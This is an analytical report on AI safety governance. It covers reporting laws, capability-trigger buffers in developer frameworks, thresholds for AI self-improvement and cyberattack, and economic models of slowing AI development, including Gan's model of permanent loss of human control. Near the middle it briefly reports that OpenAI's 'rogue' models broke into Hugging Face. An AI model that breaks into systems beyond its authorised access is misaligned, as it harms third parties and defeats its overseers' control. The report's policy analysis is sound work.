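Governments often build safeguards by passing laws. Three sets of rules now cover the most capable models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can comply with the EU AI Act.

The two state laws require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that most leading developers already did this voluntarily. The EU code requires more detail. A developer that signs it must write a safety framework and a report on how each model complies, and must send some of these documents to the European AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show compliance with the Act in another way.

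All three also require developers to report serious incidents to the authorities.

| Rules | First proposed | In effect from | Time taken | Deadline for reporting an incident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | 72 hours |
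| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 52 months | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |

The starting dates are debatable. SB 53 followed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Counting from SB 1047's introduction in February 2024, California took 23 months. The EU's count could start later, because lawmakers added specific rules for general-purpose models after the original proposal. However, the European Commission could not fine developers for breaking those rules until August 2026.

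Reporting deadlines help governments notice a danger, but they start only when the developer learns of the incident. They would not have helped during the seven months when the January break-in went unnoticed at Anthropic. The rules also differ on which incidents developers must report. Under SB 53, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury, and by then the warning time is over. The EU code gives developers five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

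Suppose a government starts work on a law at the first sign of danger and the average warning is again 24 months. It will be too late 39 percent of the time if it moves as fast as California did with SB 53, 60 percent at New York's speed, and 89 percent at the EU's. These rules mostly require developers to share information, so a law that required expensive safeguards might well take longer. The US Congress may be slower still. Winter and Bullock note that it enacted only 27 laws in 2023. Legislatures can move faster after a disaster, but a law passed then comes too late to prevent that disaster.

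### Preparing a government to act

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose a strategy they call "radical optionality", in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the ability to regulate well. They argue that this ability takes years to develop, so governments cannot wait until extremely powerful AI exists. In this report's terms, they want governments to shorten their response time without yet exercising the option to regulate.

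Winter and Bullock do not divide the response into stages, but most of their proposals would clearly speed up at least one.

| Proposal | Stage it would speed up | Main cost or risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports to government and published safety information | Noticing | Some paperwork, and possible leaks of trade secrets |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Noticing | Some unfounded lawsuits |
| Government testing and independent audits | Confirming | Public money and developers' time |
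| Sharing information between agencies and allies | Confirming and deciding | Work to keep the information secure |
| Conditional rules, and definitions that an agency can update | Deciding | Less control by elected legislators |
| Hiring experts, including a reserve for emergencies | Confirming, deciding and building | High salaries |
| Security standards for model weights | Building | Government work, and compliance costs for companies that adopt them |

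Some preparations take very little work. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required developers to report their safety test results and security measures to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

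SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks only if they are responsible for managing those risks, but an engineer on another team might be the first to see a problem. A bill before Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would fill this gap by protecting anyone at an AI company who reports a substantial and specific danger to the appropriate agency, even if the company has broken no law.

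Winter and Bullock also do not want Congress to block state AI laws before it has federal rules to replace them. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. Congress passes so few laws that it probably would not have reversed the ban or passed federal rules soon, and the ban would have kept the states from responding in its place.

The weakest part of the proposal is its attitude to cost. Winter and Bullock think governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money on preparation, because even a 5 percent chance of helping with such an important transition would justify the expense. That standard doesn't help a government decide what to do first, since dozens of projects might meet it. Even a government with plenty of money has limited staff and attention, so it would do better to ask which stage is slowest and how many months each project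 would save. If legislation takes 12 months and confirmation takes two, even instant testing would save at most two of the 14 months.

### When a small early expense pays

Tewari's model of piloting gives a more precise test. It is about companies adopting AI, not safety, and Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI and software. A company can install an AI system now, wait a year to see how good the technology becomes, or run a pilot and then decide. The pilot earns nothing by itself, but the company learns from it how to use AI.

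Let M be the quality of the technology next year and k the company's skill at using it. Installing the system next year costs I and brings in k × M, so the company will do it only if k × M is greater than I. A pilot costs c and raises the company's skill to k + ℓ. If money next year is worth δ times as much as money today, the pilot is better than waiting when

c < δ × E[max((k + ℓ)M − I, 0) − max(kM − I, 0)]

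E means the average over the possible values of M. The right-hand side is how much the pilot increases the expected profit from next year's decision.

In Tewari's example, the quality of the technology is 1 today and installation costs 2. The pilot costs 0.12 and raises the company's skill from 0.8 to 1.2. The company will install the system next year only if M is above 2.5 without a pilot, or above 1.67 with one. The last column of the table, calculated from Tewari's results, gives the highest price at which the pilot would still be better than waiting.

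| Expected quality next year | Profit from waiting | Profit from a pilot | Highest worthwhile price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 | 0.000 | −0.103 | 0.017 |
| 1.8 | 0.014 | 0.117 | 0.223 |
| 2.4 | 0.160 | 0.726 | 0.686 |

The same pilot is worth about 40 times as much in the last row as in the first. If the company expects little progress, it probably won't install the system next year, so it would rarely use what it learned from the pilot. It should therefore pay more to prepare when it expects the technology to improve faster.

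The company should sometimes skip the pilot and install the system immediately, depending on how much of the later progress the system can absorb without a new installation. In the middle row, installing now is worth 0.358 if the system absorbs 80 percent of the progress, but −0.098 if it absorbs only 20 percent. Safeguards also differ in how well they carry over to later models. Rules about who may access a model's weights will probably suit later models, so a developer can introduce them now. Filters may need to be rebuilt for each model, so a developer might prepare only the tools for building them.

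Preparing for a precaution passes the same test if it costs less than the later losses it prevents, as it does in the running example. But the main benefit in that example is a faster response, which has no counterpart in Tewari's model. A company in that model can install the system as soon as it decides to, and the worst result of waiting is a missed profit. The figures in the table therefore don't apply to precautions.

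Tewari adds that a pilot is useful only if its lessons outlast the model used in it. A developer that rehearses withdrawing a model from its customers will learn things that still apply to the next model, but if it spends the same money on a set of tests, every new model may pass them within a year.

### Misuse, outdated rules and false comfort

Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals because a government that can act quickly can also act badly. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one of the government's measures to be unconstitutional retaliation, but in September an appeals court upheld a similar measure under a different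 law, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

They propose preparing in ways that are hard to abuse. An agency that is good at testing models can do little harm with that skill alone, and elected politicians can supervise how it uses its information. This division is reasonable, but a government could notice and confirm a danger within weeks and then need a year to pass a law that lets it act. To avoid that delay, it would have to create, in advance, some power to intervene. The legislature could make that power narrow, give it an expiry date and let courts review its use, but some risk of abuse would remain.

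Preparation can also go out of date. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train. Five months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than 6 million dollars. If the governor had signed the bill, the state would have needed a new law to change the threshold. An agency could have updated it faster, which is why Winter and Bullock prefer to leave such definitions to regulators. But voters have less control over an agency, and the US Supreme Court has recently limited how much power Congress can give to agencies.

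Keeping preparation up to date costs money. If the developer in the running example pays for its preparation a second time before the trigger fires, its total cost rises from 8.3 to 10.3, slightly more than acting now. Acting now would also need upkeep, which the example leaves out. Preparation is still better than waiting as long as the developer pays for it no more than nine times.

The most troubling objection is that people may prepare and then not know when to act. A reader of Bullock's shorter version of the argument in AI Frontiers called this the harder problem. Suppose a developer can install a safeguard within a month but spends five months arguing about whether the trigger has fired. Its response time is six months, the same as if it had never prepared, and its average cost is 26.4, compared with 24.9 for a developer that did nothing in advance.

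This could be worse if a developer wrongly believes it is ready, because it may then reject a precaution it would otherwise have taken at once. Tewari recommends that a company decide before a pilot which results will lead it to go ahead afterward and which will make it stop. Without such a rule, a pilot can become a permanent expense. The same advice applies to safeguards, though a written threshold did not settle Anthropic's decision about ASL-3.

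Goals that are too distant can also discourage preparation. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's staff worked urgently on ASL-3, but lost that urgency when they turned to the next level, which seemed to require protection against states. They could try approaches that would probably fail, or make small improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. Karnofsky concludes that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. For SL5, a developer could set a series of smaller goals, such as halving, by a certain date, the rate at which data can leave its servers.

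Governments may lack people who can understand the warnings they receive. Painter worries that companies will publish detailed safety evaluations and no qualified outsider will read them. Reporting laws are of little use if the agency that receives the reports also has no one qualified to read them. Winter and Bullock consider hiring the most important part of their plan, but say that the US and the EU are struggling to fill critical AI jobs, partly because companies can pay many times a government salary. Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly ten times the funding of its US counterpart, but Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little.

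## Where to set the trigger

An organisation with enough qualified people still has to decide which test result should trigger a safeguard. If the trigger is too close to the danger level, the safeguard comes late however good the staff are. If it is too far below, the organisation will often pay for safeguards it does not need.

### A rule for the buffer

The trigger should be below the danger level by the amount that capabilities will grow during the response, plus an allowance for sudden jumps and for errors in measurement:

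trigger = danger level − growth during the response − allowance for jumps and error

Everything subtracted from the danger level is the buffer. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, gives an idea of its size. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. Suppose a developer needs three months for testing and six more for the rest of its response. Over those nine months, the best score will rise by

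14 × 9/12 = 10.5 points

That would be enough if scores rose smoothly, but they rise in steps, when someone finishes a new model. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index. The previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was 169. Allowing for another jump of 5 points raises the buffer to 15.5, or about 13 months of growth at the usual rate. (Some of those 5 points were probably ordinary growth between the two releases, so this slightly overstates the buffer.)

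To see why the jump matters, suppose the danger level were 180. A buffer of 10.5 would put the trigger at 169.5. A model scoring 169 would not set it off, and the next one, at 174, would leave only 6 points, or about five months, for a response that takes nine. With a buffer of 15.5, the model scoring 169 would already have set off the trigger, leaving just over nine months to respond.

The figure of 180 is invented. Nobody has defined a danger level on this index, so the calculation gives the size of the buffer but not the score where the trigger should go. The index also measures general ability, and a model's ability to help with a weapon may grow faster or slower than its score.

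The rule depends on future growth, which may be faster than the past trend. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives scores from Anthropic's own version of the index, which are not comparable with Epoch AI's. On those scores, Anthropic's models improved by 16.4 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by 43.6 points a year between Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview in April 2026. A developer that used the first rate to set a nine-month buffer would have had less than three and a half months at the second. The last step, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, added 9 points in two months.

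Measurement error can also be large. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts at the simulated attack on a company network, which is consistent with a true success rate from 3 to 56 percent. In biology, Anthropic had set a warning line at a doubling of experts' scores on a planning task. Claude Opus 4.5 multiplied the scores by 1.97, and Anthropic published no margin of error.

Some errors make models look safer than they are. In the network attack test, giving models ten times as much computing power improved their results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. A developer that tests on a small budget may therefore underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do with the same model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also treats any single test of a model as a lower bound on its abilities, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

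The danger level depends on who can use the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates the extra harm from cyberattacks if the public could use a model like Mythos Preview. To keep that harm below a billion dollars a year, the developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what a public service would give them. Most of the inputs are guesses, so the exact percentage is unreliable, but a developer clearly needs a lower trigger for publishing a model's weights than for using the model only internally.

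### The price of being early or late

A larger buffer makes a late response less likely and false alarms more likely. The next table uses the earlier example of a developer that needs six months to respond, gets 24 months of warning on average and can take a precaution that costs 10. The danger has a 10 percent chance of being real. The false-alarm rates are invented, and each extra month of buffer is assumed to add one month of warning.

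| Extra buffer | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of responding too late | Average cost if the loss is 1,000 | Average cost if the loss is 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 22% | 24.9 | 5.0 |
| 2 months | 35% | 15% | 19.5 | 5.7 |
| 4 months | 55% | 8% | 13.9 | 6.7 |
| 6 months | 80% | 0% | 8.2 | 8.2 |

If the loss is 1,000, the earliest of the four triggers is best, even though it would fire in four out of five cases where there is no danger. The first month of extra buffer reduces the expected harm by 3.3, so it would be worth having even if it raised the chance of a false alarm by 36 percentage points. If the loss is only 100, the latest trigger is best.

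The table leaves out the support that a commitment loses after repeated false alarms. A developer can waste less on false alarms by using two triggers. The first starts only the preparation, so a false alarm that sets off only this trigger wastes 2 instead of 10. The second starts the rest of the precaution. This works only if the triggers are far enough apart that one new model is unlikely to set off both.

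A developer could also choose a trigger that it can measure before the model exists, such as the amount of computing power it plans to use for training. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body, says that such thresholds can overwhelm evaluators with large but harmless models and miss smaller dangerous ones, so they are useful at best as a first filter. Most developers use capability thresholds instead, because capabilities are more closely linked to the danger than computing power is, and are easier to measure than the risk itself.

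### What the developers' thresholds register

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to the rule above. Its "critical capability levels" are danger levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. The company sets "alert thresholds" below them, which are meant to fire if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google DeepMind may test more often or move the alert thresholds to keep its "safety buffer" large enough.

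The company does not say how large the buffer is. As defined, the buffer covers only the time between assessments, not the time needed to build a safeguard. The company draws up a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, but says it may wait to choose the specific safeguards until the model reaches the critical level, which would be too late for a safeguard that takes months to build.

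In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" for some dangers. These mark abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm, and they could serve as an early sign of more dangerous abilities.

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development. OpenAI says it will start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision, but it doesn't say how far ahead. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions "appropriate safety margins" and gives the example of treating a model as over a threshold when the company cannot rule that out. This allows for measurement error but adds no time to respond.

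OpenAI used this approach in August 2026. In July, after its models broke into Hugging Face, people outside the company asked whether the models had already reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

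On August 7, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in another model, Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new standard. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of tasks were still on hold while engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI had acted without waiting for proof, but any buffer it had allowed was too small, because it was still building the protections when it already had a model that might need them.

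A forecast alone can trigger Anthropic's threshold for AI research. For the threshold to be met under the April 2026 version of the company's policy, quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research is a large part of the reason. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a later update to this threshold, but as of November it still concerned a doubling.

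That month Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as saying that it based the decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about the direction of the company's research.

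A trigger based on a forecast can fire early, but it depends heavily on the company's own judgment, and AI forecasts have a mixed record.

| Threshold | What sets it off | When it fires | Stated buffer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind, alert thresholds | Test results and expert judgment | Before the danger level | A "safety buffer" of unstated size |
| Google DeepMind, research acceleration | AI has already made progress substantially faster | After the speed-up, unless an alert fires first | None of its own |
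| OpenAI, High self-improvement | AI is as useful as a good engineering assistant for every researcher | Before Critical | No stated distance from Critical |
| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement | AI researcher better than any human, or five times the 2024 pace for several months | At the danger level or after it | None |
| OpenAI, Critical cyber | AI can attack many well-defended systems without human help | At the danger level | No time, but the level counts as reached if OpenAI cannot rule it out |
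| Anthropic, AI research | Doubled pace of progress, observed or expected | Before the doubling if expected, after it if observed | None in the threshold itself |

None of these thresholds comes with a buffer in points or months, so an outsider cannot check whether the company has left itself enough time.

### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

The weakest of these thresholds is probably OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, the ability of AI to speed up AI research. OpenAI worries that at that level, new capabilities and risks could appear faster than people can find and deal with them. A model reaches the level if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI calls the leading and lagging indicators. The leading indicator is an AI research scientist with superhuman ability. The lagging indicator is a full generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model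 to o3, happening in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained "for several months".

The lagging indicator fires very late. Three months at five times the normal pace is 15 months' worth of progress, and six months is two and a half years' worth. If the normal pace is 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, three months at five times that pace adds 17.5 points, more than the 15.5-point buffer calculated above. If the company then took nine months to respond and the pace held, scores would rise another 52.5 points.

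The indicator is also hard to check. OpenAI does not say how to tell whether a new step is as large as the one from o1 to o3, or how many months count as "several". Two people with the same data could reasonably disagree about whether the company had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's leading indicator, an AI that is better at research than any human, comes earlier, but perhaps not by much. Such an AI could begin speeding up progress immediately, so a trigger at that point leaves little or no buffer. OpenAI also doesn't specify a test for this indicator.

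OpenAI's High level is supposed to provide the earlier warning. The company says it must have made significant progress, by the time it reaches High, on the safety research and security that Critical will require. This is a sensible use of an early trigger, but the only safeguard the framework specifically requires for High self-improvement is better security. OpenAI also requires extra safeguards for any model it forecasts will reach Critical, which helps only if the forecast is early enough.

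A measurable trigger would be better, though tests become less useful as models improve. One candidate is METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a human. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, it was becoming less reliable by May 2026 because the leading models could do almost all of the test's tasks.

### A common threshold

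That paper, published in July 2026, proposes minimum thresholds that all developers could share and outsiders could check. For AI research, the proposed trigger is progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index at least five times faster than the trend, sustained for at least three months. The trend comes from a fixed past period. If it included recent models, a steady acceleration would keep raising it, and the trigger might never fire.

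The paper argues that this is equivalent to Anthropic's doubling if Anthropic's doubled pace lasts a year. It compares how much extra progress each threshold allows beyond the trend:

- Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months of extra progress
- OpenAI: (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months of extra progress

The two thresholds allow the same extra progress but fire in different cases. If progress ran at four times the trend, a developer would gain 12 months of extra progress in four months and three years of extra progress in a year. The proposed threshold would still never fire, because it requires a pace of five times the trend.

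In the paper's own test case, Anthropic's models improved at 2.66 times the trend in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, which was below the proposed threshold. But they had already gained about seven months of extra progress. Another three months at that pace would have brought the extra progress to 12 months, still without crossing the threshold. A better trigger would be a limit on the extra progress itself, whatever the pace.

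The paper acknowledges that its threshold is backward-looking, because it measures improvement made before the new model could help with research. It presents the threshold as a minimum that every company should be able to accept, and companies could adopt stricter ones. A company could avoid crossing the threshold by delaying a release, so the paper suggests that outside auditors may need access to unreleased models.

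For cyberattacks, the proposed trigger is the first time a model completes the entire simulated attack on a company network using a fixed amount of computing power. This trigger is much easier to check, but it may still leave little warning. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to complete the attack in any of ten attempts, but two months later Mythos Preview completed it six times.

A trigger based on partial progress, set at 15 of the attack's 32 steps, would have fired about two months before the first complete attack. Claude Opus 4.5 completed an average of 11 steps in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 in February and Mythos Preview completed 22 in April. But this trigger would also have been more likely to raise false alarms, because a model can get halfway through an attack without ever being able to finish one.

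The paper sets no floor for biological weapons. No single existing test covers the whole process of making and using such a weapon, still distinguishes between the leading models, and has the support of outside experts.

### How London dates its decision on a new flood barrier

Flood planners in London have a similar timing problem. The Thames Barrier, a line of movable gates across the river, protects the city when storms push the sea up the estuary. As the sea rises, London will need a better barrier, which will take decades to plan and build. The Environment Agency, the public body responsible for flood defences, set out how it would manage this risk until the end of the century in its *TE2100 Plan* (2012).

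The Environment Agency now intends to choose an option for the barrier by 2040 and have it in place by 2070, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. That allows 30 years for the response. The deadline for deciding is the date when London needs the barrier minus the time it takes to provide it.

The Environment Agency also has a measurable limit for the existing barrier. It can close the gates up to 50 times a year on average before the closures start to interfere with maintenance and make the barrier less reliable. It based this figure on the experience of the barrier's staff and on engineering studies from 2003 to 2009. AI developers have no comparable figure for the Epoch Capabilities Index.

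The Environment Agency is keeping all its options for the Thames Barrier open until 2040, but it is also preparing for future defences. Its *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* estimates that the whole plan will cost about £16.2 billion between 2023 and 2100, which includes securing land for them.

The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the plan's first full review brought the decision on the barrier forward from 2050 to 2040, and the deadline for adapting the defences upstream forward by 15 years, to 2050. The next review is due in 2030, so the agency revisits the plan several times within the 30 years that a single response takes. A developer that needs nine months to respond would have to review its triggers every two or three months to do the same. Google DeepMind promises to review its framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has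 reason to think the framework is inadequate.

Even this plan may be too late. *Before the flood*, from e-mc2.gr, quotes one expert who is fairly confident that the present barrier can last until 2050 or 2060 if the agency changes how it uses the barrier and raises other defences. If it lasts no longer than that, a replacement in 2070 would leave London exposed for 10 to 20 years. Another critic, Cloke, notes that London got its first barrier 31 years after the 1953 flood and objects to a "wait-and-see attitude".

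AI developers can also work backward from the danger, but they have much less evidence about when it will arrive and how long preparation will take. The average sea level rises slowly and the agency can measure it directly, whereas AI capabilities can jump between two models and a test may miss the ability that matters. Engineers can roughly estimate how long a new Thames barrier will take because they have built one before, but nobody has yet built security that would protect a model's weights from the most capable states.

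However, an AI developer can slow its own work to gain time, an advantage the Environment Agency lacks because it cannot slow the rise of the sea.

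## Slowing development while the danger is still being studied

Slowing down is a precaution in its own right, and a developer can take it before any trigger fires. Each month of delay makes customers wait longer for better models and may reduce the developer's lead. The benefit depends on how the developer uses the time. It can find out whether its earlier models have already done damage, learn more about the next one, or build better protection.

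### Damage that has not shown yet

A few quiet months after a release are reassuring only if any harm would have shown by then. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) study a planner who decides how far to raise something risky, such as the number of infections in a pandemic or the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Raising it beyond some unknown level triggers a catastrophe, which strikes only after a random delay. Liski and Salanié compare this to skating on thin ice, which cracks before it breaks. A skater who turns back at the crack will at least fall in closer to the shore. The planner in their model is worse off than the skater because the planner can't tell when the catastrophe has been triggered.

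The planner therefore has to estimate what Liski and Salanié call the legacy of the past. This is the probability that earlier steps have already set off the catastrophe, given that it has not struck yet. For a single step taken t months ago, the legacy is

c e^(−t/d) / (1 − c + c e^(−t/d))

where c is the chance that the step set off the catastrophe and d is the average delay in months, assuming a constant hazard during the delay. Just after the step, the legacy equals c. It falls with every quiet month, because a catastrophe that was under way would have become more and more likely to strike.

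In an example with invented numbers, two developers have each released four models, and each model had a 2.5 percent chance of setting off a catastrophe. The average delay is 24 months.

| Release history | Legacy now | After 12 more quiet months without a new model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model a year, the latest today | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| All four models today | 10% | 6.3% |

The developers have equally capable models, but the faster developer would have to wait about 14 months to be as confident as the slower one is now.

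Whether the faster developer should stop depends on how much stopping would reduce the damage if a catastrophe is already on its way. Liski and Salanié find that the planner should never retreat if retreating would barely reduce the damage. In what they call fatalism, a larger legacy even leads the planner to go further, because the planner may as well enjoy the benefits while they last.

If retreating would greatly reduce the damage, a planner with a large enough legacy should cut back sharply, wait while the legacy shrinks, and then expand again, eventually to the original level or beyond. In a pandemic, this means a strict lockdown followed by a period in which infections may rise again. A larger legacy makes the lockdown stricter but does not change the planner's final level.

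An AI company that runs a model on its own servers has good reason to pause. If it fears the model has started something harmful, it can withdraw the model or cut it off from other systems. A company that has published the weights gains little by withdrawing its own copy. Fatalism is still a poor guide for that company, because real companies and governments can also improve their defenses, whereas retreating is the only way to limit the damage in Liski and Salanié's model.

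The model also assumes that everyone notices the catastrophe when it strikes, which is why a period without a noticed catastrophe is informative. But nobody noticed Anthropic's January break-in for seven months. A developer that never searches its records learns little from a year in which it notices no problems, and it might learn more from a week of searching.

Stopping works in the model because the planner can later pick up where it left off. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI progress and resume it later from a worse position, and sees more promise in controlling its speed. Others worry that development might never restart. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers a very long stop unlikely because people will not forget a technology that could be so useful.

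### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that people learn about AI as time passes, and Gans assumed that they learn by using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both. In its model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad for society. Both scaling up and the passage of time reveal something about the technology. The firm cannot scale back down, so learning by scaling up may make the harm permanent, while learning by waiting delays the benefits.

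The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, either because other people bear some of the harm or because the firm captures an unusually large share of the gains. It also knows at least as much as the regulator. The regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned privately or exactly how the firm weighs gains against harm.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose that the regulator cap the level of the technology in each period. The firm pays nothing at or below the cap and faces a prohibitive penalty above it. The regulator can raise the cap as evidence of safety comes in, or leave it unchanged. It sets the cap at the level it would choose if it were developing the technology itself, using only what it knows.

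Suppose that at the next level society would gain 1 if the technology is good and lose 4 if it is bad. The firm would also gain 1, but would lose only 1. Leaving aside what either could learn by waiting, society should go ahead if the chance of a bad technology is below 20 percent, but the firm will go ahead if it is below 50 percent. A regulator will therefore keep the current cap if it puts the chance at 30 percent, and allow the next level if it puts the chance at 10 percent. If the regulator allows the next level but the firm holds back because of something it has learned, the firm must think the chance is above 50 percent, so holding back is also better for society.

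A tax would also work if the regulator knew the firm well enough. A tax of 0.6 on the next level would make this firm stop at 20 percent, as society wants. But a firm that bore almost none of the harm would pay the tax and continue until the chance was nearly 40 percent. Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) finds that there is no limit to how badly some taxes can turn out. If a technology does its harm in rare disasters, each month without one can make the firm slightly more optimistic, enough to continue when society would want it to stop.

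According to Theorem 1 in the 2026 paper, the adaptive speed limit gives society the best worst-case result across everything the firm may have learned and however reckless it may be. No policy can guarantee more than the regulator could achieve by setting the pace itself, because the firm may know no more than the regulator does. The speed limit guarantees at least that much, because a firm that goes slower than the limit does so for reasons that also benefit society.

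Theorem 2 shows that when the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only time-consistent policy with its guarantee. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never has a reason to replace it later. A regulator can therefore use the speed limit even if it cannot bind itself in advance.

Neither theorem shows where to set the cap, which is the main difficulty. To set it, the regulator needs to know how much society would gain or lose and how likely the technology is to be bad. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open who should decide and how anyone would monitor the limit. Their guarantee concerns the worst case, so another policy may do better on average. Their model also has only one firm. Finally, the cap restricts the level on each date but not the speed of increase, so a firm that has held back can jump straight to the cap, which is a weakness if sudden jumps are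 dangerous.

Koh and Sanguanmoo cite the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments as an example of how hard the timing is. In June 2026 they thought the letter had been premature, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling them up. The attack on Hugging Face came to light the next month. It would have given a regulator a reason to hold the cap where it was, though its damage was limited and it doesn't prove that the letter was right.

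### Why slower is not automatically safer

Extra time can also bring protection if researchers use it to make AI safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this possibility for one AI lab. The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI.

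Gan divides the danger into two parts. State hazard is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability in operation. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how large the step is, not on how long it takes. The total hazard in any month is

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, speed is the number of units gained per month, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

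A lab that takes twice as long to reach the final milestone still takes the same steps, so its total step hazard does not change. But it spends twice as long with each dangerous model along the way, so a steady slowdown is worthwhile only because it gives safety research more time. If that research achieved nothing, the slowdown would increase the risk. In Gan's main scenario, limiting capability research to stretch the period from 18 to 30 months would, in that case, raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

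Gan takes five inputs from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress:

- At full speed, the period between the two milestones lasts 18 months.
- The chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent.
- A strict system of risk assessment would lower it to about 40 percent.
- There are three leading companies.
- A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

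These are the group's judgments, not measurements, and Gan presents the scenario as showing what they imply.

Gan uses the 40 percent figure to work out how productive safety research is. Gan assumes that the improvement from 75 to 40 percent comes from a 12-month pause at the start. For that to be true, a month of safety research at the usual level, which uses 5 percent of the lab's computing power, must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Gan calls this the fitted productivity, but nobody has measured the real figure.

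### Promising a limit on risk and a limit on delay

A regulator may want to promise that the danger will never exceed a certain level and that development will not fall too far behind a rival. Gan calls the limit on monthly hazard a risk ceiling. In the scenario, the ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of the three companies. A development deadline limits how much later any level of capability may arrive than it would at full speed. In the scenario, that delay is at most 12 months.

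The regulator can check whether both promises are possible as follows:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Safety research must therefore halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
3. If the lab puts all its computing power into safety research, it learns 2.74 times as fast as usual. (It uses 20 times as much computing power, but the returns diminish.) At the fitted productivity, each halving then takes 2.9 months.
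4. Before rounding, 5.8 halvings take at least 17.2 months.
5. The lab has 18 + 12 = 30 months.
6. It can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 17.2/30 ≈ 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value.

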